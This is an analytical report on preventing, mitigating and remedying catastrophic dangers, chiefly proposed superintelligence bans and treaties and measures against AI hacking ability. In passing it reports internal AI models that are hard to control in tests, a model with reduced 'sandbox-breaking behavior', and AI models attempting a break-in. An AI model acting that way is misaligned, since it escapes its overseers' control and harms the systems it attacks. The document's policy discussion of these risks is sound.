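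*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in a handbook on the law of force, separates three kinds of self-defence by how soon an attack is expected. Anticipatory self-defence responds to an attack that is about to happen, such as an enemy's preparations to launch missiles. Pre-emptive self-defence stops a course of action that will soon turn into an attack, and preventive self-defence addresses a serious threat further in the future. In the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), a panel of experts held that a threatened state may use force if the attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. For threats that were "urgent but non-imminent", the panel wanted the Security Council to consider early action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*.

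The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) compares two Israeli attacks. Many people thought Israel was justified in striking first in 1967, because Arab governments had mobilised their forces and imposed a blockade. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, strongly condemned it. The 1967 attack was remedial in this report's sense, because the armies it targeted already existed. The Osirak strike was preventive in both this sense and the lawyers' sense, because Iraq did not yet have a bomb. Lawyers would also call it preventive war to attack a rival's long-established missile force out of fear of what the rival might do in ten years, but this report would class that attack as remedial because the missiles already exist.

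Deterrence influences a decision by threatening a response. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how states could deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to degrade the project's training runs or damage its data centres. If the threat worked, no state would build the system or need to carry out the sabotage, so the deterrence would be preventive. Nuclear deterrence mostly aims to stop the use of weapons that already exist, which makes it a mitigating measure. But it depends on the arsenals that create the danger, so its supporters have a reason to keep the weapons that an eliminating measure would remove.

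### Two meanings of "mitigation"

UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) defines mitigation in disaster planning as reducing the harm from a hazardous event, for example through stronger buildings. As defined here, mitigating measures also include those that make the event less likely.

UNDRR points out that "mitigation" has a different meaning in climate policy. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, defines it as "A human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases". A sink is anything that removes these gases from the air, such as a growing forest.

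Cutting emissions is preventive with respect to new gas, which it keeps out of the air. Sinks remove gas that is already there, and would eliminate the danger if people could remove enough carbon. A sea wall leaves the gas in place but reduces the harm from flooding. It is clearly a mitigating measure, though climate policy calls it adaptation. The International Court of Justice considers adaptation as well as measures that limit the gas when it assesses whether a state has met its duty to prevent harm, because adaptation also reduces the risk.

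### Cases near the line

The same measure can prevent one danger and mitigate another. Non-proliferation means keeping nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the nine countries that now have them. Suppose that export controls of the kind that support the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 keep a tenth country from building a bomb. The controls are preventive with regard to that country's arsenal, though they do nothing about the other nine. They are mitigating with regard to nuclear war in general, because that danger has existed for decades and a tenth arsenal would probably have made it worse.

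Whether a freeze on a growing arsenal would prevent an existential danger depends on how many warheads could bring down civilisation. If a state had 300 warheads and planned to have 1,000, a freeze would keep 700 from being built and leave 300 in place, which fits Haddon's strategy of creating less of a hazard. If it took 500 warheads to bring down civilisation, the freeze would prevent that danger, at least from this arsenal. If 200 were enough, the danger would already exist and the freeze would only stop it from growing. Nobody knows the real number, so a government that agreed to a freeze could not be sure whether it had prevented the danger or only limited it. The estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people suggests that the number may be low.

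The first two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention contain a preventive measure and a remedial one. Under Article I, as reproduced by NTI, an American security organisation, members promise "never in any circumstance to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. Under Article II, they must destroy any they have, or divert them to peaceful purposes, within nine months of the convention entering into force. That happened on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, so the original members had until late December of that year.

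For a state that had never made biological weapons, the convention was purely preventive. A state with a stockpile had to eliminate it and then refrain from making more. Article I is also partly remedial because it uses the word "retain", so a state that merely kept its old stocks would break the promise. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, notes that the convention supplements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had banned only the use of biological weapons. The Protocol therefore tried to lower the chance of use but left stockpiles alone, so the convention went further, at least on paper.

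Under the convention, a state can also remove a danger without destroying the material. The convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and a state can comply by converting its weapons programme to medical use. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what people intend to do with a substance as well as whether they have it.

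The most difficult cases are those in which the parts of a danger exist but nobody has put them together. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* quotes the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency as saying in April 2025 that Iran was "not far from having a nuclear weapon" but did not have one. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June, and the United States joined the attack. The strikes cut off the inspectors' access. In September, Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reported that the agency could not account for about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

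Lawyers disagreed about the strikes partly because they disagreed about how close a threat has to be to justify self-defence. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action* argues that an Iranian attack was imminent, given the intelligence Israel cited. Opinio Juris and the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) both conclude that the strikes were not lawful self-defence. None of this settles whether the danger existed, since a state can have either a weapon or a plan to use one without having the other.

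If a danger is a standing capacity for catastrophe, the question is how much has to be in place before the capacity is there. One workable test is whether the holder could cause the catastrophe by its own decision, with what it already has, before anyone else could step in. A finished bomb with its core in a separate vault passes this test, because its owner could put it together in hours. A stock of enriched uranium without a finished weapon probably does not, if inspectors are watching it. Shipping that uranium abroad would eliminate the stockpile and help to prevent the bomb. (One new arsenal would not by itself threaten humanity, but the reasoning is the same for dangers that would.)

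If inspectors lose track of the uranium, other governments have less chance to step in before someone turns it into a weapon. Under this test, the stockpile is then closer to being a danger in its own right, even though it hasn't physically changed. On this view, the inspectors' access helps keep the danger from arising, and an attack that ends their access can undo some of what it was meant to achieve.

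The same test is harder to apply to superintelligence. Companies already have chips, data and training methods, but nobody knows which further step would produce superintelligence. Psychiatry has a similar problem because, according to *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry*, no biological marker shows when a disorder begins. A government could impose a ban as a preventive measure and later learn that a laboratory had already built a superintelligent system.

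### Which danger, and in whose hands

Whether a measure is preventive or remedial depends on which danger people mean, who would hold it and when they act. Once those are fixed, the answer is a matter of fact, though it may be hard to find out. For example, a supporter of non-proliferation might say that it prevented a nuclear danger, and a critic might reply that the danger is still there. They may both be right if the supporter means a new arsenal and the critic means the nine existing ones.

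Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a ban on it would be preventive for every company and state. If one of them built it, the ban would still be preventive for the others, but it would do nothing about the existing system, which would need a remedial measure.

Preventive and remedial measures also differ in the conditions they start from, however people describe the danger. Before anyone has built a weapon, people may not know how to make it, and no army relies on it. A state that dismantles its last warhead still has the engineers, the designs and the knowledge that the weapon works. Eliminating nuclear warheads would therefore not restore the conditions of 1940, when nobody knew how to make one.

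## Halting superintelligence before it is built

Nobody has built superintelligence, and no government or company depends on it, so it is roughly where nuclear weapons were in 1940. People who want to prevent it from being built have proposed national laws and a treaty. Some want a halt that could later be lifted, and others want a permanent ban.

### From an open statement to two bills

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until both scientists and the public are satisfied. Public opposition alone could therefore keep the ban in place. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll by the institute in which 64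 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The statement has no legal force and does not explain how a ban would work.

ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's non-profit, has drafted laws to stop superintelligence from being built and campaigns for national bans as a first step towards an international one. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat of extinction. This goes too far, because a slower pace could give researchers time to learn how to control such a system, which is the main reason other campaigners give for a halt.

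Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, as Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

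ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill that Sobel introduced has almost the same definition, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Nobody can safely test for such a power by letting a system use it, so much of the draft deals with what it calls precursors. Suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and for what. Developers would have to take precautions against improving their systems' ability to do four things without meaningful human direction: hack, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology. Automating AI research would itself be a crime.

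A person who built superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could pay up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft applies only to activities in the United Kingdom, but it obliges the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. It has no clause for lifting the ban, though a later Parliament could repeal it.

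In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) reports that the government refused to support the bill and was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but a backbencher's bill has little chance of passing without the government's help. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* lists four things he wants governments to agree on: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. He did not include a ban on superintelligence.

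In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause development of other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems that take at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules.

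People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, adds that companies would face a "corporate death penalty" and that the new agency would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". This power is remedial because the agency could use it only if the ban had failed.

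Sanders and Casar formally introduced their bills in late September. Both are in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats won large majorities in November's elections, but these may not be enough to enact an AI bill. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that such a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote, but that overriding a presidential veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, would be much harder. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

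Other members of Congress have proposed less restrictive measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Companies could still build more capable models under these bills, and a model would already exist by the time it failed its evaluation.

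### How a draft treaty would work

National bans leave the hardest problem, stopping other countries, to later diplomacy. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposed a treaty to address this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the only initial members of its executive council. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also estimate that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

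The treaty would mainly limit training, the process in which chips process huge amounts of data to produce a model. It would measure each training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither.

Companies had already passed the upper limit when the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, people could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The American pause would have allowed both training runs, since its limit is ten times higher. The MIRI researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

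Chips are easier to track than operations, because advanced chips are expensive and few companies make them. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. The rule would therefore make it slow to break the upper limit in secret, but would do much less to protect the lower one.

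Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. The draft treaty suggests using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether the chips in each facility were running existing models, which the treaty would allow, or training new ones. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking and leave owners freer to use the chips.

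The treaty also restricts research, which the MIRI researchers admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A single discovery can also cut the computation needed suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven.

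The ban on research would cover work that makes general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. It would allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. The MIRI researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblower schemes. Medium-sized training runs would be restricted to approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research.

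If a country openly refused to comply, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions, and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. After that, its members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft compares this to past interventions against breaches of arms control. Such means can include bombing, as when Israel attacked the Osirak reactor.

The draft's conditions for ending the halt are more detailed than those of the October statement. They may include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under international monitoring. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The MIRI researchers think all this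 could take decades. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough. They also doubt that AI systems will soon do the alignment research themselves, a common hope in AI companies, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be safe enough to use.

The researchers acknowledge the treaty's weaknesses. In 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign it, so the researchers propose starting with modest steps such as sharing information. The United States would lose its lead under the treaty, and inspections could expose secrets. They acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track chips and AI researchers, but they think superintelligence controlled by a few company executives would be a worse threat to freedom. Because the treaty leaves existing chips in place,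 a country that openly broke it could advance quickly. The treaty also depends on AI continuing to need enormous training runs, but by 2025 developers were already getting better results by letting models reason for longer after training.

### Whether rivals would keep to a halt

The most common objection to a halt is that a rival would carry on. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Pethokoukis wrote that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Supporters of a halt mostly agree that one country cannot do it alone, but they disagree with him about whether stopping could be in the interest of both rivals.

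Roussel and colleagues use game theory to argue that they could. (Two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement.) In their model two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 if the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W.
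- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same scale, and both states pay it no matter who built the system. If C is 2, catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it races and wins, and no chance if it pauses and wins. The 15 per cent is a reasonable guess based on surveys of AI researchers, who give higher figures for a wider class of disasters than for extinction alone.

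If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B is the risk it accepts divided by σ. For example, if the states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1 and the racing state accepts a risk of 0.15, then B is 1.5 and e^B is about 4.5. Racing against a pausing rival therefore raises a state's odds from even to about 4.5 to 1, an 82 per cent chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because it gets nothing if the rival wins safely. The table gives one state's payoffs for three values of C, calculated from the model's formulas.

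| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred that neither did. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is 4, each state does best by copying the other, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. They call this world Trust, because the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing whatever the other does, and they call this world Safe Harmony. With these settings, Preemption changes to Trust at a C of about 1.59, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.86.

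In the fourth world, Subversion, the state that is behind races while the leader pauses. This requires the leader to be well ahead. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and C is 2. If both pause, the state that is behind has a 12 per cent chance of winning, but it can raise this to 38 per cent by racing. The leader still does better to pause, because it will probably win anyway and does not want to add to the risk by racing.

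A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier. With the states level again, reducing the prize W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also helps, because racing then gives less of an advantage. Doubling the uncertainty σ to 0.2, with W back at 1, lowers the thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16.

The model is a good answer to the claim that racing is always in a state's interest. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably put C far above 10. It also shows why a state has so little reason to pause alone. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if both states race, and it falls only to about 12 per cent if one pauses, because the other will probably win.

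But the model's "pause" is more favorable than a real one. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and always wins safely, so if both pause, one of them ends up with a superintelligence it can control. This describes a temporary halt during which someone solves the safety problem, not a permanent ban or a halt that leaves the problem unsolved.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk figure. The model assumes that a state gains speed in proportion to the risk it accepts, but leaders may think they can gain speed without much risk. If they believed that racing carried a 1 per cent risk and gave the same advantage as before, the first threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 38. A leader who puts the risk at 1 per cent may well underestimate the cost too.

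Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of AI safety institutes that followed. These show concern, but none required a government to risk losing the AI race. More recent American policy suggests less concern. Trump has made winning the race with China a priority, and the Associated Press puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British figure.

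The researchers list other simplifications. Their game has one round and two players, and they expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. It also treats each state as a single mind, whereas a president who faces an election in two years may care more about the next quarter's growth than about a risk in the next decade. The model also leaves out verification. In the Trust world, where the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, inspections like those in the MIRI treaty could be decisive. A similar attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed.

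### Defining what to ban

Superintelligence has no agreed definition, and a criminal law needs one. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their American bill, Sanders and Casar include any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release instead describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". The difference matters because a system that only matches people is much closer to what companies already sell. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

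This is a strong objection to the wording. If a ban covers systems that people already use, part of it is remedial, and the government has to decide what to do with those systems. The sponsors could narrow the definition, but they would face the problem ControlAI met in Britain. A definition based on the power to defeat a government excludes today's chatbots, but officials may not be able to tell whether a system has that power until it is too late.

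Supporters of a halt reply that the law can forbid something measurable instead. Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would only have to count chips and check training runs, not recognise superintelligence. The British draft limits particular skills and the automation of research. This largely answers the objection, but limits that are easier to enforce tend to match the feared danger less closely. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would forbid many models that nobody thinks dangerous, and could still miss a dangerous one trained efficiently.

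### Doubts about the danger and the cost

Some critics think there is nothing to ban. In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, wrote that nobody yet had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He considered it premature to worry about how to control one smarter than people.

AI has advanced a great deal since then. LBC reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November 2026 that companies "are now using AI to build their next models". But LeCun's doubt was partly about methods, and today's methods may still fall short of superintelligence. The MIRI researchers reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waits for a clear sign may get it too late.

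If LeCun is right, a ban on superintelligence alone would impose almost no burden, because nobody could build it for a long time anyway. Limits on chips, training and research would be burdensome from the first day. His doubt is therefore a better argument against the MIRI treaty, which includes such limits, than against the October statement, although a ban without them would be very hard to enforce.

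The more powerful superintelligence would be, the greater the benefits lost by halting it. Roussel and colleagues mention possible breakthroughs in science, medicine and economic productivity. The MIRI researchers accept that their treaty would forgo benefits and hurt industry and financial markets, but reply that people could keep using today's models and develop specialised ones. This would preserve many of the benefits, but not those that only larger general models could bring, and some people might die without the new treatments such models could have helped develop.

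A halt would postpone most of these benefits, while a permanent ban would prevent them. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, even though Sanders's case rests on a lack of control, a problem researchers might one day solve. The October statement seems better designed on this point because its ban would end if the reasons for it no longer applied.

Other critics would let development continue and focus on resilience, for instance by strengthening computer networks against AI attacks. The MIRI researchers think at least one new danger would outpace such defences.

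### Whether a halt would still be preventive

A halt is preventive only while the danger does not exist. Two reports from November 2026 bear on how long that will be true.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these internal models have been hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release the strongest of them safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

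In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used the company's internal data to estimate the pace of progress. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

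Neither report shows that anyone has built superintelligence. A model can be hard to control in a test without being able to end civilisation, and even faster research must make more progress to reach superintelligence. A halt at the end of 2026 would still be a preventive measure against superintelligence, but it would come too late for the models that worry the companies' own staff. A ban on training would leave those models on the companies' servers, where people could keep using them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

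The treaty proposed by MIRI researchers allows people to run existing models because it assumes that none of them is dangerous enough to forbid. If a company had already trained one that could cause a catastrophe, they write, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspections. The same would be true of a model that could do most AI research by itself. It could keep finding more efficient ways to train its successors, which would weaken any limit on chips.

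This is why METR's finding matters even if no such model exists yet. The MIRI researchers assumed that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, small, unmonitored training runs could match the runs the treaty bans in a little over four years. METR did not measure this rate, but if AI's help had raised it to ninefold a year, the gap would close in about two years. Limits that look cautious when governments sign a treaty could be out of date before inspectors have found all the chips.

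In its letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement. But it believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee them.

Governments also know little about the companies' models. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A government that imposed a halt now would therefore first have to find out which models exist. ControlAI's draft provides for this by letting inspectors enter a company's premises and test its systems without the company watching. The home secretary could also order a company to stop using a dangerous system for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law.

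## Reducing AI dangers that already exist

A ban on superintelligence would do nothing about the AI models people already use, some of which can do serious harm, most clearly by hacking. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by having it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Forkast reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network.

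Nobody has shown that AI's ability to hack could end civilisation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that evidence of severe disruption falls well short of evidence of a permanent loss, because each step from one to the other needs its own argument. Hacking is still a useful test of remedial measures because the danger already exists, people are trying to reduce it, and some of the results can be counted.

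### Withdrawing a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A company can publish the weights or keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model. If it keeps them, it can withdraw the model by ending that access, so customers can no longer misuse it. But while the weights exist, staff could still use the model and a thief could steal it. Deleting every copy would remove those dangers too, although the company would still have the data, methods and engineers to train a similar model.

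Deleting one AI model achieves little if rivals have others like it, so most measures taken so far mitigate the danger. Companies restrict who can use a model and add safeguards that block dangerous requests. Programmers patch the flaws that attackers exploit, and security teams respond to break-ins. Governments can also prepare hospitals and power grids to keep working during an attack.

### Two ways to handle one capability

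Moonshot and Anthropic released models with strong hacking skills within three weeks of each other in autumn 2026, and dealt with the danger differently.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. The company intended to publish the model's weights and said it did not want them to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The older K3 had solved 33.3 per cent.

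The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, probably because hacking draws heavily on general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. They did change the model's rank, though. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so the unfiltered version would have beaten it, but the released version did not. Moonshot's filtering prevented the added danger of a public model with more hacking skill, and it mitigated the danger of AI hacking in general.

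Anthropic left its model's potentially dangerous abilities in place and restricted access to them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but separate programs called classifiers screen requests and block risky ones, such as requests to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). A less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked cybersecurity requests. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that Anthropic's business customers without this approval can still use Mythos through a product that scans code for flaws.

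This approach leaves defenders with the model's full ability. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known software flaws. Moonshot's 81 per cent comes from a different test, so the two figures cannot be compared directly. Anthropic can also adjust its safeguards after release. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, and the company says the protection is as robust as before.

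The main weakness of Anthropic's approach is that the model still has the dangerous ability. The approach depends on classifiers recognising harmful requests, staff vetting applicants well, and the weights staying secret. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without Fable's classifiers. These safeguards are also new. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic said no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anthropic released the first Fable on 9 June. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that the company deliberately set to block too much.

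Moonshot's filtering does not depend on controlling who can use the model, so it is better suited to a model that anyone can download. But the filtering weakens the model for defenders as much as for attackers, and Moonshot cannot correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files, pass them on and run the model on their own or rented computers. The developer can take down its download page, but it cannot delete other people's copies or count them. Its classifiers run on its own servers, so they do not protect a model that runs elsewhere. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can weaken the refusals with further training. Forkast reports that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits even before anyone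 tampered with them.

This makes published weights harder to eliminate than warheads. Warheads contain plutonium or enriched uranium, scarce materials that inspectors can weigh, but no inspector could confirm that every copy of a file had been deleted.

Further training can also add skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, which helped raise its hacking score from 33.3 to 81 per cent. Few outsiders could afford that much training, and a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) is expensive even to run. But computing gets cheaper, and the model's files remain available.

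The table compares what each measure can do for a model on its developer's servers and for one whose weights are public.

| Measure | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model or delete its weights | Effective if nobody else has a copy | Other people's copies remain |
| Restrict access | Effective if vetting and security are good | No effect on existing copies |
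| Update safeguards | Applies to all users at once | Users can ignore the update |
| Patch vulnerable software | Helps | Helps |
| Respond to attacks and keep services running | Helps | Helps |

Restricting access to the most capable models still delays the spread of their hacking skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports an AI Security Institute estimate that two recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, an open model will match Mythos 5.2 between March and June 2027. The gap may be longer for the most difficult work. K3, an open model, did not manage a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models managed about 20.

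### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, which lessens the damage when something goes wrong. They argue against non-proliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls and limits on open weights.

They doubt that non-proliferation can work for long, because knowledge of how to build these models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They also think non-proliferation makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, everyone depends on the same few systems, and one flaw can affect all of them. If a restricted model leaks, people who relied on the restriction may have no other defence ready.

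Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often lacks the context needed to identify a harmful request. An email that asks someone to open an attachment may be an ordinary message or an attempt to steal a password, depending on who sends it and why. Mail filters and web browsers have more of this context, so defences are better placed there. Defenders can also use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Beyond computer security, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen democratic institutions, protect whistleblowers and collect reports of AI incidents. Many of these measures would be worthwhile even if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

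The shrinking gap between open and closed models supports their doubt about non-proliferation. There is also some evidence that openness helps defenders. The Decoder reports that open-weight models helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in 2026. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

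Restricted access and resilience can work together. If defenders get a powerful model several months before attackers have anything similar, they can use that time to repair their software. How much this helps depends on how quickly they can repair it.

### A backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic began such an attempt in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers early access to its Mythos models. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. It keeps a public ledger of these flaws.

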